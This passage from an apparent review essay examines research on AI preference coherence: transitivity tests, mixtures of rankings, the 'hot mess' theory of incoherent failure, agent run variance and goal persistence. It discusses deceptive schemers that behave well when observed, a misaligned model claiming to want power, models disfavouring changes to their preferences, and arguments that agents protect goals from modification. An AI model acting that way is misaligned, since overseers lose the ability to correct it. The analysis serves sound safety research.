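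Developers can also train a ranking into a model. Buchanan and Foster retrained an open model to match chosen levels of risk tolerance with high precision. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. If future systems have orderly preferences, training could be the reason, even if the systems never notice and repair their own losses.

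### Whether a forced choice can detect a gap

Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by decisiveness, which is how reliably a model picks the same outcome when a comparison is repeated and the options are reordered. Larger models were more decisive. The researchers call decisiveness a proxy, and it is a weak one because completeness allows indifference. An agent indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences but the lowest possible decisiveness.

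In a forced choice, an agent with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models without a clear preference often gave the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B". The researchers averaged the answers over both orders, which produced an even split, and interpreted this as indifference. Treating the answers this way improved the fit of their utility models. But a model that couldn't rank the two outcomes might respond in the same way, so researchers can't use a forced choice to tell a gap from indifference.

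The small-improvement test could still tell them apart. If A+ is supplier A with a small discount, a model with a gap between A and B should choose A+ over A nearly every time but still choose A+ and B about equally often when offered those two.

Even with such questions in the data, the Thurstonian formula could hide the gap. For example, A+ could have an average utility of 1, and A and B averages of 0, with a spread of 0.1 for A+ and A and 10 for B. The formula then predicts that the model will almost always choose A+ over A, but will choose A+ over B only 54 percent of the time. The fit would represent the gap as a large spread in B's value, and could still be excellent. To find gaps, researchers would have to examine the answers about improved options directly.

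Buchanan and Foster define completeness differently, as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. A model that couldn't rank two portfolios but still answered "A" would get a perfect score. Neither measure can therefore show whether models have the gaps in their preferences that Thornley hopes to use to make agents accept shutdown.

### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the inconsistencies in models' choices are too structured to be noise around a single ranking. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items to compare in pairs. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Every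 pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

Their main test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, the condition requires

P(A ≻ C) ≥ max( P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) ).

If A, B and C lie in that order on one scale, A and C are at least as far apart as either is from B, so noise should reverse the choice between A and C no more often than it reverses the other two choices. If the model chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. A figure of 75 percent would violate the condition even though the preferences form no cycle.

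Sampling alone will produce some violations, so Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of answers from a baseline in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their overall win rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real violations were larger than the baseline predicted. This held when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so differences between prompts can't fully explain the excess. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about nine points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

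Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain the results, and they count Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model among those they have ruled out. That goes too far. Their argument covers models in which the noise has the same distribution for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own spread. A single ranking with unequal spreads can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as this example shows:

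| Outcome | Average utility | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.1 | 10 |

The formula gives P(A ≻ B) = 1.000, P(B ≻ C) = 0.504 and P(A ≻ C) = 0.544. Strong stochastic transitivity would require P(A ≻ C) to be at least 1.000. C might be a new supplier that the model rates as excellent on some occasions and dreadful on others. Because the ratings vary so much, even A, which is clearly better than B, beats C only slightly more than half the time.

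Some patterns would still rule out the Thurstonian formula. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, the formula allows P(A ≻ C) to be lower than the larger of P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C), but not lower than both. The clearest violation is a majority cycle, in which the model also usually chooses C over A. Under the formula, the option chosen more often must have the higher average, so A's average would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

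Chawla and colleagues describe one such cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. This suggests that the model has no single ranking of those three people. The overall test scores combine majority cycles with milder violations, so they don't show how often Mazeika and colleagues' formula fails.

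A majority cycle can arise even if the model never uses a circular ranking. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described how this happens in elections, and the result is now known as the voting paradox. Suppose a purchasing agent ranks suppliers by price a third of the time, by speed a third of the time, and by quality a third of the time:

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
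| Price | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Quality | C | A | B |

Suppose an agent ranks options by price, quality or speed, and uses each ranking a third of the time. Price and quality favor A over B, so the agent chooses A over B two-thirds of the time. It also chooses B over C two-thirds of the time, because price and speed favor B, and C over A two-thirds of the time, because speed and quality favor C. An observer who saw only these totals would find a cycle, even though each ranking is transitive.

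This agent still differs from the circular buyer, which always goes around the circle in the same direction. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the three choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of such rankings, the probabilities of the three choices add up to at most 2. They add up to exactly 2 for the agent in the table and to 3 for the circular buyer. Three majorities of 90 percent would add up to 2.7, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them.

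How easily a trader could exploit the mixture depends on how often the agent changes standards. If it keeps one standard for a whole conversation, its choices there can't form a cycle. If it picks a standard separately for each question, three answers will form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, compared with 1/4 if it chose each answer by tossing a coin. Chawla and colleagues put each comparison in a separate prompt, so their results don't show whether a model would keep one standard through a longer exchange.

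To test the idea, they fitted a model with up to five rankings. In ranking k, each item i has a score θₖ(i), and the model uses that ranking with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then ignores the scores and tosses a coin. The overall probability of choosing i over j is

P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θₖ(j) − θₖ(i))) ].

They hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

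The number of rankings varied widely. Fitting the answers to the car dilemmas took nearly all five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers fitted the same kind of mixture to human answers and found three rankings. One, with 59 percent of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 percent, favored doctors and executives. A model trained on text by people who disagree might well reproduce several of their rankings.

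But several rankings don't always mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among American cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Population is a matter of fact, so this difference reflects confusion rather than conflicting values. The mixtures also leave some violations unexplained. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for three of the tasks, yet it violated strong stochastic transitivity on all three by more than the baseline predicted.

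### Presentation order and the effect of pooling

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, put mixtures to a stricter test and found much less support for them. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a woman swerving to run over a squirrel or a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for his rival team. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, which made 21 pairs of principles. The researchers took the scenarios from a collection by Clifford and colleagues, sorted them into six versions of these pairs at different levels of severity, and showed each version in both orders, which produced 60 choice sets across the five models. They read the probability that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of sampling answers, so chance variation between samples couldn't affect the results.

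| Hypothesis | What it requires | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak ranking | The model follows the ranking at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One decisive ranking | The model follows the ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | Some weighted mixture of transitive rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 |

Thirty-six out of 60 sets is far better than chance. Random choices would form a ranking only 0.24 percent of the time, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways to decide 21 pairs are rankings. The test is also demanding, because a set fails if even one of its 35 triples contains a cycle. If each triple independently had a 1 percent chance of a cycle, about 30 percent of sets would fail. The observed failure rate of 40 percent is therefore closer to Mazeika and colleagues' figure than it first appears.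 But cycles probably cluster in particular sets, so the true rate per triple is probably higher than this calculation suggests.

GPT-5.2 had a weak ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive one in 6. No other model had a decisive ranking in more than one set.

Presentation order made a large difference. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the particular cycles that prevented one. Some of these changes may be minor, since two nearly equal wrongs trading places is enough to count, but others are not. In one version, Grok 4.1 Fast treated physical cruelty as the worst of the seven wrongs, but with the options reversed it treated cruelty as the second mildest.

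Grok's choices formed a proper ranking in both orders, but the ranking changed with the order, so Grok failed on behavioral consistency, not transitivity. This would still matter to a firm whose purchasing agent ranked suppliers differently when an alphabetical list was reversed.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models now passed the tests for a weak ranking and for a mixture. All four ranked physical cruelty worst and disloyalty mildest, as most people did in an earlier study. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed the mixture test in all 12 of its sets, and the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok matched none of the rankings those models had actually used.

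Averaging over the order of the options can hide intransitive choices. In an extreme case, a model might always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when the options appear in one order, and reverse all three choices when the order is switched. No mixture of transitive rankings can explain either set of choices, but their average is an even split on every pair, which a mixture can explain.

If several sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. With single rankings, averaging can mislead. The average may not follow a ranking even though every set does, or it may follow one when the sets do not. Wasson and colleagues give an example of the first case, in which the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The majority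 choices in each set follow a ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

This explains much of why the two studies disagree about mixtures. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders, and pooling favors mixtures. If the ranking changes with the wording or order, the fitted mixture may only reflect the effects of the prompts. But they repeated their test of transitivity separately for each wording and order, so the violations don't depend on pooling.

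The studies also tested different things, since Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict better than one, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture of rankings fits exactly. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still not fit exactly. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 99 percent of the time, and A over C 97 percent of the time. It clearly has a decisive ranking, but no mixture fits exactly. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. The model makes each of those choices 1 percent of the time, so a mixture that matches them can put C above A at most 2 percent of the time, but the model chooses C over A 3 percent of the time. To resolve the disagreement, someone would need to fit mixtures separately for each wording and order, and report how far the predictions are from the observed probabilities.

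Mazeika and colleagues' results raise a similar question, because they averaged over both orders before fitting their utilities. If the order only makes a model more likely to pick the first option, averaging removes that bias and reveals the model's ranking. But if the order changes the ranking, as it did for Grok, the average may describe a ranking that the model never uses. Averaging improved the fit, but that doesn't show which is the case, since averaging can also hide real differences.

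None of this evidence covers the largest models when they reason before answering. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off because they needed the probabilities of the first word. Chawla and colleagues tested some reasoning models, which still violated strong stochastic transitivity, but none of their models had more than 35 billion parameters.

### Whether models act on what they say they prefer

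A ranking of outcomes matters more for safety if it affects what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found some preferences that would be alarming in an agent that acted on them. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, although the researchers caution that this doesn't show models resisting such changes.

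Researchers came closer to testing behavior by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the ranking extends beyond choices between "A" and "B", but naming a painting is still a statement of preference, and the answer has no consequences for the model.

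Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had models play a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt tells the model to maximize its points, but picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, closer human oversight or less computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earns the model free time. A model that trades points off against penalties should pick 3 when the penalty is mild and a lower number when it is severe. The researchers ran the game 50 times at each intensity for each of 48 combinations of model and consequence.

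The model's choices varied with the intensity in 23 of the 48 combinations. The researchers detected no trade-off in 26. According to the abstract, only five combinations showed what they considered coherent preferences, but the percentage in the introduction works out to four.

These results are weaker evidence against a ranking than they seem. A model that always takes the 3 points is doing what the prompt asked, and its choices fit a utility function in which points outweigh everything else. The erratic cases are stronger evidence. Mikaelson and colleagues report unstable transitions in 45.8 percent of the combinations, and a model that gives up points to avoid a mild penalty but accepts a severe one isn't weighing points against penalties consistently.

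In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models. The outcomes were government policies, or lives saved in particular countries, religious groups or animal species. A Thurstonian model predicted held-out choices with 94.4 percent accuracy on average, so the seven language models had orderly preferences by the usual standard.

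Next, the researchers asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two versions of the same prompt, one offering an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece was better without seeing what the prompt had offered.

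| Comparison | Share of wins for the first condition |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 comparisons, offering models an outcome they preferred made almost no difference to their writing. The 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate ran from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A direct plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it.

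This result shows that a strong ranking in forced choices does not automatically work as an incentive. If it did, the preferred outcomes should have had an effect at least somewhat like the plea's. It also rules out a large average effect on the quality of these kinds of writing, but not an advantage of two or three percentage points.

The preferences may still be real. A translator may prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, or that extra effort would win the competition. And a ranking doesn't show how much more a model values one outcome than another. A model might always choose to save lives in one country over another, but consider both well worth the effort.

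However, the models produced worse work when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no outcome, even after Zhou and Ackerman excluded outright refusals. The researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught models to oppose, so this could be a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than an effect of each model's own ranking. Either way, the result shows that the promised outcome can affect how well a model writes.

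Preferences may also affect what a model chooses or recommends without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A purchasing agent that prefers one country's suppliers might draft equally careful contracts for all of them and still send most of its orders to that country.

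## The view that capable AI will fail inconsistently

Some researchers expect that when a very capable AI system does something its makers did not want, it will usually be making a mistake it would not repeat, and will seldom be steadily pursuing a goal of its own. Sohl-Dickstein named this the hot mess theory. He had noticed that misbehaving language models almost never pursue a clear goal in place of their instructions, and that a small change in the prompt or in the random numbers used for sampling often changes what they do. He also argued that serving a single goal strictly constrains a system's behavior, and that this constraint becomes harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex.

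### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the idea by surveying fourteen colleagues, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. According to Hägele and colleagues, four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked.) Nobody ranked both attributes or knew the hypothesis.

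Within each category (living creatures, institutions and AI models), the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those that the other group ranked as less coherent. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which is unsurprising because the three phrasings of the coherence question concern different properties. Behavior that fits a single fixed utility function requires goal stability and complete, transitive preferences. A self-consistent set of goals requires only that the goals be compatible, so a university that teaches, does research and runs a hospital can have one. An entity can undermine itself because it lacks goal stability, like a person who keeps making and dropping the same resolution, or because it lacks cross-instance unity.

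The later experiments measured whether an entity would do the same thing again in the same situation, which none of the three phrasings covers.

The correlation may also arise because simple entities, like the thermostat, have few chances to act at cross-purposes. Sohl-Dickstein suggested another explanation, that people may understand fewer of a crow's actions than of a sea anemone's and mistake the ones they don't understand for incoherence. For institutions, the correlation may come from how the examples were chosen. An institution probably needs some mix of intelligence and coherence to become well known, so one with neither won't be on the list. Among the institutions listed, the less intelligent will then tend to be more coherent, even if the two traits are unrelated in general. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment, and it is evidence more about how a few experts use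 the word "coherent" than about how AI systems behave.

### Error as bias and variance

Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and their colleagues then looked for something they could measure. They borrowed a standard decomposition from statistics. If a system attempts the same task many times, its bias is the distance between its average result and the correct one, and its variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. With squared distances,

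Error = Bias² + Variance,

and error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

Error incoherence = Variance / Error.

Suppose one system has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, so its error is 0.10 and its incoherence is 0.1. A second system has a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0009, so its error is 0.001 and its incoherence is 0.9. The second system has a hundredth of the first's error and less than a tenth of its variance. It scores as more incoherent only because its squared bias is smaller by an even larger factor.

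Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. These models were current when the researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, but are now several generations old. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), real software bugs to fix (SWE-bench), and questions about matters such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of sample questions at the start of the prompt, with three attempts per set. The variance on those tasks therefore combines the effects of rerunning a prompt and changing its context.

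### Reasoning length, model size and repeated attempts

The researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, or by how many actions the coding agents took. Their most consistent result was that error incoherence rose with length on every kind of task. On the science questions, bias and variance both grew, but variance grew faster. Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

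Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at their median length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much less consistent. The researchers call this natural overthinking. By contrast, raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

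One critic argued that even the comparison within questions leaves the cause open. On a given question, a short chain of reasoning may reach only one or two plausible answers, while a long one can reach several. The scatter would then come from the question, and any solver would show it. A model may also reason longer on the attempts where it is already unsure. The budget result fits the second explanation better than the idea that long reasoning itself makes errors inconsistent, since more room to reason did not have that effect. The correlation with length is well supported, but the experiments don't establish that length is the cause.

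As Qwen3 models grew, their error incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest fifth of questions it tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate at every level of difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions and so made up more of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

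Averaging several attempts reduces incoherence. In theory, the average of E independent attempts has the same bias as one attempt but only 1/E of the variance, and the researchers confirmed this on o4-mini with up to 32 attempts. For the second system in the example above, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.0009 to 0.0001 and the incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. This works for answers to questions, but not for irreversible actions, such as a purchasing agent placing an order that can't be cancelled.

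### A network trained to pursue one objective

Hägele and colleagues also built a case in which they knew the objective exactly. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that walks downhill on a mathematical surface. The surface is a bowl in four dimensions,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape, which is fifty times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. The networks learned from 20,000 recorded walks to predict the next step from the current position. The researchers then placed each network at 4,096 starting points and let it take 2,048 steps on its own, so that any mistake changed the position from which it took the next step.

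Larger networks ended closer to the bottom. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was incoherent. The researchers concluded that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. If that held for advanced AI, failures would come from poor execution more often than from a wrong goal.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. A network that can't follow the path ends in the wrong place even if it wasn't heading for another one. A coauthor of the paper replied that a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way, and that a lack of ability can cause one. This reply defends the measurement but not the conclusion about goals. If the early bias didn't come from a wrong goal, its decline doesn't show that the networks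 acquired the right one.

The variance in this experiment also differs from the variance in the others because it came from differences between starting points. The networks always chose the most probable next symbol, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. In the terms defined earlier, the networks were behaviorally consistent when rerun, but they did not succeed equally from every starting point.

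This weakens the reply to another criticism. RobertM had complained that the paper stressed rising incoherence although most of its experiments showed incoherence falling or staying level as models grew. An author replied that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the evidence on scale show a clear rise. Those two are the survey, which records opinions, and the trained networks, which would give identical results if rerun. The third, in which researchers reran language models, gave the mixed result.

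### Whether the ratio rises because accuracy does

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the raw data and found a reason to doubt even the mixed result. In multiple-choice tests where each attempt yields a single letter, the formula that Hägele and colleagues used puts a model's "average" answer almost entirely on the letter it chose most often. Over a set of questions, the measure then comes down to roughly

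Error incoherence ≈ (attempts that differ from the model's usual answer) / (attempts that are wrong).

If the usual answer to a question is correct, every wrong answer differs from the usual one, so the ratio for that question is 1. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum incoherence score. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

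The ratio can therefore rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model and a large model each answer ten questions ten times. On each question, the small model gives its usual answer eight times and the large model nine times. If a model's usual answer to a question is wrong, its other answers to that question are wrong too.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the usual answer is right | 5 | 9 |
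| Questions where the usual answer is wrong | 5 | 1 |
| Attempts that differ from the usual answer, out of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong attempts, out of 100 | 60 | 19 |
| Error incoherence | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The large model changes its answer half as often, but its error incoherence is higher, because it has eliminated most of its consistent mistakes.

The coding measure has a similar feature. If an agent passes a software test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for that test it equals p, the agent's success rate.

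Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same answers: the entropy (spread) of the answers, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt differs from the usual answer, and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families scored lower than the smallest on all four measures. The science questions gave the same result. So the larger models in these families were more consistent even on hard questions, which removes most of the evidence that scale makes language models less consistent.

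This criticism applies less to the finding about reasoning length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest. Lower accuracy should usually reduce the ratio, but both the ratio and the variance itself rose. Models do seem to give more scattered answers to questions that take them longer, as one might expect when questions are near the limit of their ability.

### From inconsistent errors to inconsistent goals

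In an essay, RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherent". RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is extremely "incoherent" by the paper's measure, and asked why this should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests. One of the paper's authors replied that having such a model would be a much better position to be in, because any goal it pursued that it wasn't trained for would probably differ between instances and over time.

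That reply goes beyond what the experiments measured. They compared final answers, test results and end positions with a known target, and scatter in those is compatible with each of the other properties:

- An agent can have a complete and transitive ranking and still produce inconsistent errors. The wavering buyer names its higher-ranked supplier nine times in ten. If that supplier is the correct answer, the multiple-choice formula counts all of the buyer's errors as variance.
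- Comparing separate runs doesn't show what happens within one. Each run could fix on a different wrong objective and keep it to the end, which would produce high variance together with perfect goal stability. One of the authors acknowledged that they hadn't studied whether the errors within a single transcript are related.
- Different outputs from different instances may serve the same outcome. If instances reached incompatible end states when nothing about their assignments differed, that would be some evidence against cross-instance unity. But the experiments scored each run separately and never had instances act in a shared world.

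Some goals call for inconsistent behavior. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves vary as much as possible. A commenter made this point about games in general, and it also applies to tasks that reward exploration.

The same essay also accuses the paper of assuming away deceptive schemers, meaning AI systems that behave well under observation in order to pursue a hidden goal later. An author answered that the framework covers them, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted, which counts as bias. But the test would measure that bias only if it included a situation in which the schemer acted on its plan. In any other test, the schemer would give the intended answers with an occasional slip. Its measured errors would then be almost pure variance, so a high score for incoherence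 can't rule out a hidden goal.

The authors accepted part of this criticism. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they studied. The abstract for the ICLR machine learning conference uses "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

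They did not give up the forecast. One author pointed out that researchers have often predicted the total error of large models correctly by measuring how error falls with size in small ones. The author said that such measured trends should predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The record for total error is good, but those trends are smooth and recur across many kinds of model. The trend on hard questions gives little to extrapolate from, because it is noisy, is missing in one of three model families and reverses under other measures of the same answers. The trend with length is a better candidate, but it describes questions of varying difficulty for models of fixed ability, and a question that is hard for today's models may be easy for later ones.

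Another commenter multiplied intelligence by coherence, much as Sohl-Dickstein had, and called the product competence. The commenter thought the older arguments about AI risk survive if "intelligence" is replaced with "competence" throughout, and expected training and competition to eliminate systems too disorganized to get things done. In answer to a similar point, the authors said that developers work to reduce total error and put no particular pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. Both views can be right, since the second system in the earlier example is far more competent than the first, yet variance makes up nine-tenths of its remaining error. Pressure for competence is a good reason to expect rarer failures, but it doesn't determine what form they will take.

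### Variation that isn't confusion

A coherent agent may also vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it doesn't care about the outcome. Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both causes. They wrote 175 short questions that were either high in stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to every model 20 times and had another language model sort the answers into incompatible positions. If a fraction pₖ of the answers takes position k, the spread is

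H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

and e^H gives the effective number of positions. It equals 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two incompatible positions.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Each kept to a single position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. This is compatible with the finding that errors scatter on hard questions, because the researchers chose questions that a competent model should answer consistently. They also caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent, but the results do show that current models aren't inconsistent about everything.

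The models that did contradict themselves were ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which earlier work had found to be broadly misaligned, averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked to describe itself, it gave five incompatible accounts. When asked about unintended goals, it said in one answer that it wanted power and in another that it wanted a better world no matter what it took.

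Narrow training probably made the misaligned models disorganized, so their inconsistency is weak evidence for the hot mess theory. Two models trained on politically slanted answers about economics were also less consistent than the original model, but matched it when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data. The insecure-code model also scored 16 percentage points lower than the original on a test of school mathematics, so some of its contradictions may reflect lost ability. A model that became misaligned through ordinary, broad training might be much more consistent.

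### Newer agents on repeated tasks

Even the most capable AI agents still vary a great deal between runs on tasks with many steps. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave recent models the same software engineering tasks five times each. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar overall success, earning full credit on 23.4 and 26.6 percent of runs respectively, but Opus 5.5's scores varied almost twice as much within a task, with a typical standard deviation of 13.6 points against Astra's 7.3. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks than Astra (47 against 36), but on all five runs for fewer tasks (9 against 15).

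The same benchmark shows how an average can hide the variation. Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest spread within tasks, 16.9 points, but the most stable total score across runs, because chance gains on some tasks offset chance losses on others.

How systematically an agent fails also depends on the kind of mistake. *CausalDS* (2026) tested data-analysis agents three times on each task. When an agent made a mistake of data-science method at least once on a task, it made one on all three runs 51.9 percent of the time. The figure was 35.6 percent for reasoning mistakes and 8.3 percent for tool and software failures. A single ratio for all errors would therefore partly reflect which kinds of mistake the test happened to provoke.

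Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models' results were often as consistent as those of larger models, or more so, and suggested that this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Some of the variation between runs is harmless. The agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order.

Two studies describe how runs diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, traces the differences to a few decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares each run with the sequence of tools that successful runs usually share. Across 11 families of models, agents left that sequence gradually, and single early mistakes didn't account for the failures. This second account fits Hägele and colleagues' suggestion that variance builds up over a run unless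 something corrects it. It is also a reason to check an agent throughout its work rather than guard only a few critical choices. Neither account requires the agent's objective to change, because an agent can stray from the usual sequence of tools while still trying to finish its task.

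## The view that a lasting objective is what matters, and whether agents keep one

An agent that strays from the usual sequence of tools may still be working toward the same result on its thousandth step as on its first. On one view, this persistence matters more than the order of the agent's preferences or the pattern of its errors. An agent that keeps one objective can retry failed steps, work around obstacles and build on earlier gains, so it can accomplish a great deal even if its preferences contain gaps or cycles. The buyer with circular preferences loses a small fee on every trip around its suppliers. But if it keeps a factory supplied for ten years, it will affect the firm far more than a buyer that has transitive preferences but loses track of its job after an hour.

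The same persistence could make an agent dangerous. Arike and colleagues point out in *Technical Report* that scheming becomes much riskier if a model can pursue a deceptive goal for a long time.

### What a goal has to survive

A purchasing agent instructed to minimize cost could lose that objective in several ways. During a long task, it may lose track of the instruction among thousands of orders and messages, even though nobody wants to change it. A plant manager might pressure it to adopt a different objective by repeatedly writing that speed matters more. The developer might also change its weights through retraining, perhaps by rewarding fast deliveries.

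An agent that keeps its goal in one of these situations may lose it in another. It could process ten thousand routine orders and then abandon its goal after reading a single persuasive email. Retraining is also less of a threat to a goal that comes from the prompt, because the firm can give the same prompt to the retrained model, which may follow it as well as before.

The origin of the goal matters too. An assigned goal is one that a developer or user writes into the prompt. An unprompted goal is one the system would pursue without being told to, as when a purchasing agent avoids polluting suppliers although nobody mentioned pollution. Unprompted goals are harder to study because researchers have to infer them instead of reading them in the instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is no established method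 for inferring them reliably.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

The main theoretical reason to expect lasting goals is that an agent may protect them deliberately. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and protecting their goals from modification is one of these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a more careful version, which he called goal-content integrity. The argument runs as follows:

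1. The agent has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and this goal concerns the future.
2. What the agent does later will affect how fully it achieves that goal.
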